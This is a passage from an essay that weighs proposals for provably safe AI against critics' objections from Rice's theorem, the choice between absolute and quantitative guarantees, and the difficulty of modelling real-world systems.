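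The two sides also disagree about how strong a guarantee should be. Dickson says most supporters believe that proofs can reduce the failure rate to zero. That fits some of Tegmark and Omohundro's claims, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees, and their DNA example allows a small risk. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. This comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds, but it offers little support for proofs, because drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials.

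Other critics argue from undecidability. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Omohundro answers that developers don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems that are easy to verify.

A rule that an AI system may run only if it comes with a valid proof of safety can work despite undecidability, because enforcing it requires only a proof checker, which always halts. Its drawback is that it would exclude some safe systems, since no sound method can prove them all safe. It could exclude a great many if developers keep training large networks without regard to verification.

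The difficulty of modelling is the stronger objection, because developers can choose a program that is easy to verify but have to model the human body as it is. Its strength depends on the requirement. For a gate at a railway crossing, engineers can measure the speed of the trains and the delay of the motor, and add a margin to both. For a chatbot that must never mislead anyone, they lack the model of its readers and the definition of "mislead" that they would need.
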